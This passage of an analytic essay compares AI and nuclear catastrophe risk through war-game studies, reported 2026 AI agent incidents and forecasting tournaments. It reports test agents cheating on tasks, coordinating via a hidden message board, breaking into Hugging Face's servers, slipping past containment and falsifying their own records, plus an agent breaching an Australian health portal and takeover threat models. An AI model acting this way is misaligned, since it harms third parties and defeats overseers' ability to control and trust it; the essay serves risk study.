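But the officials in Pauly's records were in no danger either, and they still held back. People bring their experience into a game. Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes RAND's war games of the 1950s, where many players had fled or lived through the Second World War. So fear of dying is not the only source of restraint, and a machine might learn some of the others from human writing. The Japanese results suggest that this can happen, although restraint that depends on the language the machine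 reasons in is not very reliable.

Another, less comforting explanation from Payne is that the human taboo may look stronger than it is because no crisis has yet tested it hard enough. *Politically unthinkable*, a 2024 article on nuclear strategy, argues that nuclear weapons are used in scenarios, though not in practice since 1945, because the scenarios leave out the political difficulties of using them. If so, some of the models' apparent recklessness comes from the way people write scenarios.

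Real fear does not reliably make people careful. *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (Anderson, 2022) quotes Robert Kennedy recalling that the crisis brought out unexpected strengths in some people, while "for others the pressure is too overwhelming." An AI would not break down under pressure as those people did.

The lack of fear also makes the results hard to apply. An AI that stood to lose something it valued might be more careful in a real crisis than in a game. The models' choices would be a better guide to the behaviour of an AI adviser with nothing to lose, since it would be in much the same position as they were. Attacking before the other side does is one of the most dangerous decisions in a crisis, and it doesn't require fear. The only time a model deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games, it was Gemini, after reading that its opponent was preparing a nuclear attack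 and that whoever struck first would probably survive.

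## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 were near misses of the same kind

The models in the simulated crises could not hurt anyone, but in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems, and commentators began to compare the situation to October 1962. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, proposed calling it the "Bay of Bots" crisis. Kluth (2026), in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, looked for lessons in Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons.

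As with the nuclear incidents, the danger depends on how many steps remained before mass death and on what prevented each one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation and break into a practice target through one particular flaw. By accident, perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to break into that way.

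Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents expected an automated judge to read the record of their work and reject any cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a judge, so answers the agents had already worked out would have earned full marks.

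The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had replaced the affected credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement.

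OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, twelve days after they reached the internet. It had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of the software store. They shut it down and fixed the flaw, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI's staff underestimated a real alarm, unlike Petrov, who correctly dismissed a false one in 1983.

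The alarm that finally led to the discovery came on 19 July, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says customer data and products were unaffected. The known harm was the exposure of private data and credentials, plus the cost of repairs.

The investigators' account has limits. OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove confidential details. The records were also so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

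### The Australian health portal

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to the BBC's *Australia launches urgent review after OpenAI program hacks government health portal* (2026), OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government in September by emailing an agency's general inbox. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, made the breach public on 23 September. The Irish Times' *Could the Australian health service website hack happen here?* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported breach of a government website by an AI agent.

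*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The BBC calls the data "private, but not sensitive." Albanese said the agent was not thought to have reached any personal information, though the investigation was continuing (Digi.no, *Open AI-agent hacket helsevesenet i Australia*, 2026). Siobhan Kennedy makes a stronger claim, that the agents came close to private medical records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

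Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government seems to have stopped the agent, since neither knew about the breach at the time. Sam Altman said the agents "took actions we did not intend," which leaves open what this agent was trying to do.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

An incident in the spring may be a better comparison with 1962 than the hacks. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) argues that the real close call came then, when an AI under human supervision misled the American military.

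During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made the finding look reliable. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the intelligence and halted the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war."

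### The steps that remained

The table compares these incidents with the one on the submarine B-59.

| Incident | Next steps toward mass death | What prevented each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The agents keep operating after their discovery | Safeguards: Hugging Face cut their access and OpenAI shut the models down |
| | They gain control of something that could kill many people | No such aim, and probably too little ability |
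| | They use it to kill | No known aim of this kind |
| | They overcome the human response | Too little ability |
| Australia | The agent moves from statistics to systems that patients depend on | Unclear |
| | It uses those systems to harm patients | No known aim of this kind |
| | The harm spreads far beyond Australia | Probably too little ability |
| Chinese ship | American forces board the ship | Safeguard: officials rechecked the intelligence |
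| | China responds with force | Events never got this far |
| | The fighting grows into a full-scale nuclear war | Events never got this far |
| B-59 | The crew fires the nuclear torpedo | Safeguards: the captain calmed down and consulted two officers, and another officer held the keys |
| | The United States replies with nuclear weapons | Events never got this far |
| | The exchange grows into a full-scale nuclear war | Events never got this far |

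The number of steps left before a catastrophe matters less than their size, since any step can be split into two. In 1962 the weapons were ready, and the American plan for using them would have killed hundreds of millions of people. The remaining steps needed only decisions or mistakes by people who already had the means. The agents at Hugging Face had no weapon, were not known to be seeking one, and were only trying to get a better test score. Even if the agent in Australia had somehow killed everyone in the country, about 27 million people, the toll would have been roughly a thirtieth of the deaths that would count as a global catastrophe.

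Neither hack was therefore a near miss of the 1962 kind. The incident with the ship was closer to one, because a boarding could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers. But several large steps would still have remained before nuclear war, and a confrontation over one ship is less likely to escalate than one between forces already on high alert, as in 1962. Biddle's claim that the incident could have led to human extinction goes too far, because even a full-scale nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

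The incidents also differ in who was responsible. Suppose an agent's share of the danger includes only what it does in pursuit of its own goals. The false report about the ship then counts toward the human share, like Love's imagined missile launch. The attack on Hugging Face counts toward the agents' share, because OpenAI's instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw and they knew they were breaking the rules.

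The missing aim was the most important barrier at Hugging Face, but nobody had designed it as a safeguard. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. The researchers did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. A narrow aim can make an agent harmless in one situation and dangerous in another, for example if the information it wants is on a hospital's computers.

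Disagreement among the agents did not prevent the attack at Hugging Face either. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part. This supports the earlier worry that copies of one mind would tend to agree in a crisis. At least one agent refused, but this made no difference because hundreds of others could do the same work. On B-59, by contrast, one calm officer may have been enough to prevent a launch, because the submarine had only one nuclear torpedo.

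Some agents also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One that had a large part of its budget left first objected that it would be throwing away its chance, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Failing a test is much less serious than dying, but these choices are some evidence that threatening a single copy may not deter it.

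The agents' lack of ability is likely to be the first barrier to disappear. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together did things that no single agent could have done. RAND considered it necessary for causing extinction that agents could run power stations or replace the people who do, and hacking skill alone would not let them do that. But it could give an agent access to more dangerous equipment than Hugging Face owns.

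The failures of containment are also a warning, as the Concorde's burst tyres were. Between late May and 19 July, OpenAI's agents repeatedly got past the controls around them. None of these escapes came close to killing anyone, but their frequency suggests that people should not rely on the same controls to hold a more dangerous agent.

### When an accident looks like an attack

In Siobhan Kennedy's parallel with 1962, the danger is that a state might be unable to tell a runaway agent from a deliberate attack, even if the AI had no aim of killing anyone. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asks what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website, or a Chinese agent hacked an American one. Each government would need a way to convince the other that it had not ordered the attack. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing says that distrust would make such an incident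 more dangerous, because people would not know whether a model had gone wrong or someone had acted on purpose.

Hugging Face and OpenAI took a week from the end of an attack to realise that they were probably investigating the same incident. Cyber Daily reports that Hugging Face said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that its industry had been predicting. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The companies made the connection only on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials. They were in the same country and willing to share evidence, so rival governments might take much longer.

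The Joint Chiefs made a similar mistake about the U-2 shot down over Cuba, and President Kennedy's patience prevented a reprisal.

Governments would have more time to respond to a hacked website than to a missile warning. They could investigate for weeks without losing their ability to respond, and they would have no reason to think that nuclear missiles were on the way. The danger would be much greater if an agent got into a missile-warning system, or disabled military communications during a crisis over Taiwan. Leaders might then see the intrusion as the start of an attack and feel they had to act before they knew who was responsible.

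Even a truthful explanation might not help, because a government that had ordered the attack would also blame a runaway agent. In Payne's war games, Claude reasoned that an accident could provide cover for deliberate escalation. A government could support its explanation by sharing the agents' records, but these might reveal how its own systems worked. Japan had the same problem in 1904, when showing Russia its war plan would have made the plan less effective.

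The records might also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the agents they studied had falsified parts of their own records. The cases were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool an automated judge they imagined, apparently not to deceive people. But the same techniques could make it harder for a government to establish what its own agent had done, let alone prove it to a rival.

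### A hotline without a test ban

Within a year of the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed on two measures that made their rivalry somewhat safer. In June 1963 they agreed to create a hotline, which opened on 30 August and carried written messages directly between the two capitals, so leaders could explain an accident much faster. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, and the arms race continued, but it set a real limit on testing, and each party could check much of the others' compliance from a distance. The U-2 that strayed over Siberia had been collecting the kind of radioactive dust that would reveal an atmospheric test.

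Siobhan Kennedy wrote on 25 September 2026 that American and Chinese officials had discussed a "notification system" for AI safety, and wondered whether President Trump would ever agree to one. The White House announced an agreement the same day, at the end of a visit by President Xi Jinping. According to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. The next round was due by November. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though the Chinese statement gave few details.

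The United States and China committed in September to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither government announced that one was working. Officials had also discussed early warnings of AI threats before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. An early warning would be more useful than an explanation after the damage, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

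The main weakness of the comparison with the hotline is that a hotline can't help until someone discovers the incident. In 1962 leaders often knew what they wanted to tell each other but could not send the message quickly. OpenAI learned of the Australian breach about two months after it happened, and no hotline could have carried a warning before then. The first people to discover such an incident may also work for a company, so a channel between governments will help only if companies report to their own governments quickly, and by a better route than an email to a general inbox.

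The summit produced no equivalent of the test ban. A modest version might require companies to test hacking agents only on computers not connected to the internet. Inspectors would find this much harder to verify than a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, because a test inside a data centre leaves no radioactive dust for planes to collect.

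## Forecasts that put AI and nuclear war on one scale

The AI incidents of 2026 were too few, and fell too far short of mass death, to support an estimate of the probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. Existing estimates rely on people's judgement instead. The most useful ones come from studies that asked the same questions about AI and nuclear weapons, because a flaw in the method should affect both answers.

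### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI and in nuclear weapons. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another and revised their forecasts. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the Institute gave prizes for good explanations.

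Forecasters usually win prizes once the outcome is known. That would take too long for a question about 2100, and nobody would be alive to collect a prize for predicting human extinction. For dates after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. The highest scores went to those who predicted other people's answers most accurately. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, reports some evidence that people who do well at this are also accurate over short periods, but nobody knows whether they are accurate over decades.

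The table gives the median estimates for 2100. The nuclear figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. Catastrophe again means that more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

| | Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | Catastrophe from AI | Extinction from nuclear weapons | Extinction from AI |
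|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Experts in each field | 8% | 12% | 0.55% | 3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Their median forecasts imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in six AI catastrophes.

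The experts also rated AI the greater risk at both thresholds, but their ranking is weaker evidence than the superforecasters'. The superforecasters judged both risks, while the expert estimates came from 13 nuclear experts on nuclear weapons and about 30 AI experts on AI, and specialists may overrate the danger they study.

Nuclear war would probably leave survivors in places nobody had a reason to bomb. *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that participants ranked AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk because an AI could hunt survivors down. Some teams also imagined an AI using up resources people need or cooling the planet to suit itself. Others replied that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them.

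The ranking for extinction also depends on the date. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, at 0.001 percent against 0.0001 percent. By 2050, they thought AI was three times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause it. In 2022 they evidently expected the danger from AI to come mostly after 2030.

Humans could also destroy themselves with engineered diseases. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from these at 0.8 percent and of extinction at 0.01 percent. Even with these figures added to the nuclear ones, the danger from AI is still smaller than the baseline for a global catastrophe and larger for extinction, by the superforecasters' estimates. The baseline is only approximate, because forecasters had to imagine nuclear risk in a world that also contained AI and were unsure how AI would affect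 that risk.

Although the superforecasters ranked AI below nuclear war as a cause of catastrophe, both groups gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers. Hadshar suggests they thought work on AI risk was underfunded compared with work on nuclear risk.

### Ord's one in ten

The best-known estimates of this kind are older and come from *The Precipice*, in which Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values.

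Ord's broader definition covers outcomes that the tournament left out, such as an AI taking permanent control without killing anyone. This could explain part of the gap between his 10 percent estimate for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Their estimates for nuclear war were much closer, at 0.1 percent for Ord and 0.074 percent for the superforecasters.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the nuclear figure were three times higher and the AI figure three times lower, AI would still be about 11 times as dangerous. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post, calls a factor of three surprisingly confident for such a subject. It also notes that Ord does not say exactly whether the AI figure covers only systems that pursue goals of their own, or also obedient systems in the hands of a tyrant. If it includes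 the obedient systems, some of the 10 percent should count as danger from humans.

James Fodor, a critic of the book, complains that Ord never shows how he arrived at his numbers, so nobody can check them. Fodor's own estimate multiplies four steps:

1. An AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything appears within a century (50 percent).
2. It gains the power to dominate humanity (10 percent).
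3. It has a reason to do so (10 percent).
4. It wipes humanity out or keeps control permanently (10 percent).

The product is 0.05 percent, which is one two-hundredth of Ord's figure for AI and half of his figure for nuclear war. (Hadshar lists it as 0.0005 percent, apparently by mistaking the fraction for a percentage.)

Fodor's 50 percent for the first step now looks too low. He thought the AI methods of the time had deep limitations, such as being unable to generalise from one task to another. But raising that figure to 100 percent would only double the result, so the argument depends mainly on the other three steps.

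He has a good reason for caution about the second step. Hitler and Stalin won power by taking over existing governments and keeping the loyalty of followers, not by being the cleverest people of their generation. Doing the same could be hard for a machine. Still, Fodor treats the steps as roughly independent, and they probably are not. An AI that is likely to succeed in taking control is also more likely to want to try, as Tarsney's model suggests. If the first step were certain and the other three had a 30 percent chance each, the result would be 2.7 percent. Fodor says that his numbers should not be taken very seriously, but writing out the steps lets readers see which one a critic rejects.

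### The 2026 panel

The Institute now also runs a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced its 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who would make forecasts about AI every month. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Institute asked them about global catastrophes, using the same threshold as in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

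| Median expert's estimate of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. Subtracting the median for AI leaves about 5 percent for everything else, including nuclear war, though subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate. The Institute also calculated each expert's own ratio of AI risk to total risk, and the median was 67 percent under rapid progress and about 30 percent under slow progress. So if AI advances quickly, the typical expert on this panel expects it to be a larger danger than all the others combined.

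These shares partly reflect how people assign blame. Some experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. They might count a nuclear war that began with a faulty AI report as an AI catastrophe, even though the AI was not pursuing goals of its own.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Some expected such events to frighten governments into taking protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

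Different wording can produce a much higher estimate. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, saw a one-in-five chance that within five years AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This is consistent with the panel's 1 percent by 2030 because the survey counted much less severe outcomes. The panel's threshold is more than 160 times the death toll of a disaster that killed five million people, and AI could gain dangerous weapons capabilities without killing anyone.

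### Why the two sets of figures do not line up

In 2022 the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent, and in 2026 the median panel member gave 10 percent, even assuming rapid progress. These figures do not show that experts have become calmer.

The 2022 estimates average over every future that the forecasters thought possible, including ones in which AI stagnated. Each of the 2026 estimates assumes a particular kind of progress. Combining them into an overall probability requires judging how likely each kind is. If rapid progress had a 20 percent chance and slow progress an 80 percent chance, the overall risk would be 3.6 percent. With those chances swapped, it would be 8.4 percent. A real calculation would also have to include futures between the two.

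The tournament's experts were also more likely than its superforecasters to have ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. A commenter there also reported that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

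A survey after the tournament offers a somewhat better comparison because it included conditional questions. The superforecasters who answered had given a median probability of 0.225 percent to human extinction from AI by 2100. When the Institute told respondents to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose to 1 percent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent.

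The Institute did not ask the same question about a global catastrophe. If the superforecasters' estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI had risen by the same factor, it would have gone from 2.13 percent to more than 9 percent, well above their 4 percent for nuclear weapons. Doubts about how soon AGI would arrive may therefore explain why they ranked AI below nuclear weapons for catastrophe but not for extinction. Someone who shared their other views but now expected AGI within a few years could reasonably rank AI first for both.

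### The forecasters' record

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer the medians to any one person's forecast.

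Both groups underestimated AI. Across four tests of its abilities, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

Later forecasts over a shorter period were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was right or fairly close on four of the five benchmarks it discussed. On the fifth, a test of cybersecurity skills called Cybench, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This error matters because AI agents used such skills against Hugging Face the following year.

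A forecaster who underestimated what AI could do at the Olympiad could still be right that nobody will lose control of AI. The 2025 review found no significant link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters had a clearly better record. But the superforecasters' answers after the tournament show that they would have rated the danger higher if they had been sure of AGI by 2070, so for them, at least, faster progress is a reason to raise the estimate.

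The reciprocal scores suggest the opposite. The fifth of superforecasters with the best scores put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.088 percent, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24 percent. These groups had only 16 and 5 people. The superforecasters also owed their advantage to predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may mainly reflect how well they knew their colleagues.

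*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument between the two sides hardly changed anyone's view. The organisers suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, because a result that could embarrass them was decades away. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

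In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Institute's research director describes a later, smaller project with 22 people. The sceptics put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the worried group put it at 25 percent. After 50 to 100 hours of work they had barely converged, although both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Much of their disagreement was about when the danger would come. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population, the sceptics gave 30 percent and the worried group 40 percent.

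### What survival would prove

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such contests suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Even waiting until 2100 would settle little. If AI had caused human extinction by then, nobody would be left to update. If it had not, the result would favour the superforecasters over the AI experts by a factor of only 1.03, because the superforecasters' median probability for that outcome was 99.62 percent and the experts' was 97 percent.

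Small probabilities are also hard to state. According to a comment under the announcement, the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude when the Institute asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. An Institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. Superforecasters handle probabilities more often and should be less affected by the format, but nobody seems to have tested this in the tournament. Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

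This problem affects the size of the estimates more than their ranking. If people overstate all tiny probabilities, they probably overstate the risk of extinction from nuclear war as well as from AI. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons, so some of the variation comes from how fragile people think the world is in general. The superforecasters' fivefold ratio between AI and nuclear extinction risk could therefore be roughly right even if both figures were far too high.

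### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he considers the current risks low.

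Hubinger's estimate is far above the medians. The panel gave a 5 percent chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, even under rapid progress. Hubinger gives at least a 10 percent chance that everyone will die by about 2036. Spread evenly over the decade, 10 percent is a little over 1 percent a year. That is close to Hellman's rate for a major nuclear war before 2022, but human extinction would be a far worse outcome.

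According to Axios, Samuel Marks, another research lead at Anthropic, also said that human extinction or a similarly bad outcome could come within the next few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. Marks gave no probability, and one reader might take "could" to mean 1 percent while another takes it to mean 30 percent.

Expert statements like these deserve some weight because people who build and test AI systems know things about them that outsiders do not. Hubinger's remarks were also awkward for his employer, which makes them harder to dismiss as advertising. But he didn't explain how he reached his conclusion, and nobody has checked his accuracy on a series of similar forecasts. Researchers who give a number in public may also be more worried than colleagues who keep quiet, and people who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety.

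Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war in 1962 was the same kind of testimony. He knew better than almost anyone what the American government might do next, but he didn't know about the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Similarly, Hubinger may know a great deal about how Anthropic trains its models but much less about whether an AI could keep power stations running without people, or how quickly governments would act if an AI got out of control.

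## Whether a new agent would add to human self-destruction or reduce it

Hubinger's estimate covers only the danger that AI would bring. Whether AI would raise or lower the total danger also depends on how much of the nuclear danger it would remove, and on how much danger the prospect of AI would add by turning humans against one another.

### The case that humans are the greater danger

Cerf and Waytz argue that human decision-making is a far bigger threat than AI, and that AI is the best available tool against it. They report that senior leaders in war games involving weapons of mass destruction showed an "alarming tendency" to start catastrophic attacks. They also report that in their own research, AI mostly made the choice that people rejected at first but accepted after more thought. Such an adviser would have been useful on 16 October 1962, when Kennedy and most of his advisers wanted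 to bomb Cuba and needed days to change their minds.

Their article gives no figures for either finding, however, and the officials in the war games that Pauly studied held back. Most of the other evidence concerns everyday harms. Cerf and Waytz cite estimates that human error causes 98 percent of American road accidents and 95 percent of security breaches, but these figures are high partly because humans do nearly all the driving and run nearly all the computers. A fair comparison would use rates, such as accidents per mile for drivers and bad advice per crisis for presidential advisers, but nobody has measured the rate of bad advice for AI.

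A stronger version of the argument concerns future risk. After the Cold War, trade and closer international ties seemed to be making war among great powers less likely, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed how quickly such progress can reverse. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with "more usable" tactical weapons. If humans will keep running the risk of nuclear war and have no reliable way to reduce it, a wiser agent could provide one, and anyone who wants to ban AI should be able to propose an alternative.

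Fearon blames wars between rational rivals on private information and promises that nobody can enforce, and AI might help with both problems. According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, very capable AI could help states monitor arms control agreements, bind themselves to their commitments and avoid misjudging one another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest using AI inspectors to confirm that a rival's AI project respects agreed limits without revealing the project's secrets. Similar inspectors might one day count warheads.

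Astronomers have seen no sign of intelligence elsewhere in the galaxy, and some people take this as a further reason to fear humans more than AI. They argue that an AI that destroyed its makers could spread to other stars, whereas a civilisation that destroyed itself with nuclear weapons would leave nothing to detect. But astronomers would also see nothing if intelligent life were very rare, so this is weak evidence about either danger.

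### A risk run every year and a risk run once

The danger from nuclear weapons builds up over time. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, calls this a state risk, because it lasts as long as the world stays in a vulnerable state. The arrival of superintelligence would be a step risk, a single dangerous transition. If the transition went well, the AI could protect humanity from other dangers.

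Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient might die during the operation, but without it faces a small risk of death every day, and those risks add up. Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, while humanity without superintelligence is not.

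Suppose that without AI, humans run a yearly risk h of some disaster for T years. An AI would end that risk at once, but building it brings a one-time risk x of an equally bad disaster. Building it lowers the total only if:

x < 1 − (1 − h)^T

The right-hand side is the chance that humans would have caused the disaster anyway. The table applies the formula to a century. The first two rows use Hellman's rates, and the last uses a round figure close to the estimates of both Ord and the superforecasters.

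| Disaster counted on both sides | Yearly risk without AI | Highest one-time risk that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of a nuclear weapon in war | 0.2–1% | 18–63% |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Human extinction through nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.1% |

The limits in the first and last rows differ by a factor of at least 180. Some might argue that a 10 percent risk of extinction from AI is acceptable because nuclear war has a 63 percent chance of happening this century. That argument mixes up two rows, because it compares the death of everyone with a war that could be as small as a single torpedo fired at a destroyer.

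In 2022, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a higher median probability than AI of causing a global catastrophe, but a lower one of causing extinction. By these estimates, an AI that ended all nuclear risk would have made a catastrophe less likely and extinction more likely. The experts' medians were higher for AI in both cases, so by their estimates the same AI would have made both outcomes more likely.

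An aligned superintelligence might also prevent engineered pandemics and other disasters, which would raise the limit. Ord's total of one in six, with one in ten from misaligned AI, leaves a chance of about 7 percent for all other existential catastrophes. That is far above the 0.1 percent for nuclear war, so the case for using AI to reduce existential risk depends much more on those other dangers. The 7 percent is still below the 10 percent from AI, but the gap is small compared with Ord's own margin of error.

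The result also depends on T. At 0.2 percent a year, the break-even risk is 2 percent over ten years and 86 percent over a thousand. Over an unlimited future it approaches 100 percent, because humanity would eventually destroy itself if the annual risk never fell. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) draws this conclusion, but it holds only if humans never make themselves safer without the agent. A better choice for T is the number of years humans would need to solve the problem without it. Treaties and smaller arsenals could also lower h, and halving h would cut the limits in the first row to between 10 and 39 percent.

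### When AI removes only part of the danger

If the yearly risk falls from h to g instead of to zero, the condition becomes:

x < 1 − [(1 − h) / (1 − g)]^T

An AI that halved a yearly risk of disaster of 0.2 to 1 percent would be worth a one-time risk of 10 to 40 percent of the same disaster, but no such risk would be justified if the AI left the yearly risk unchanged.

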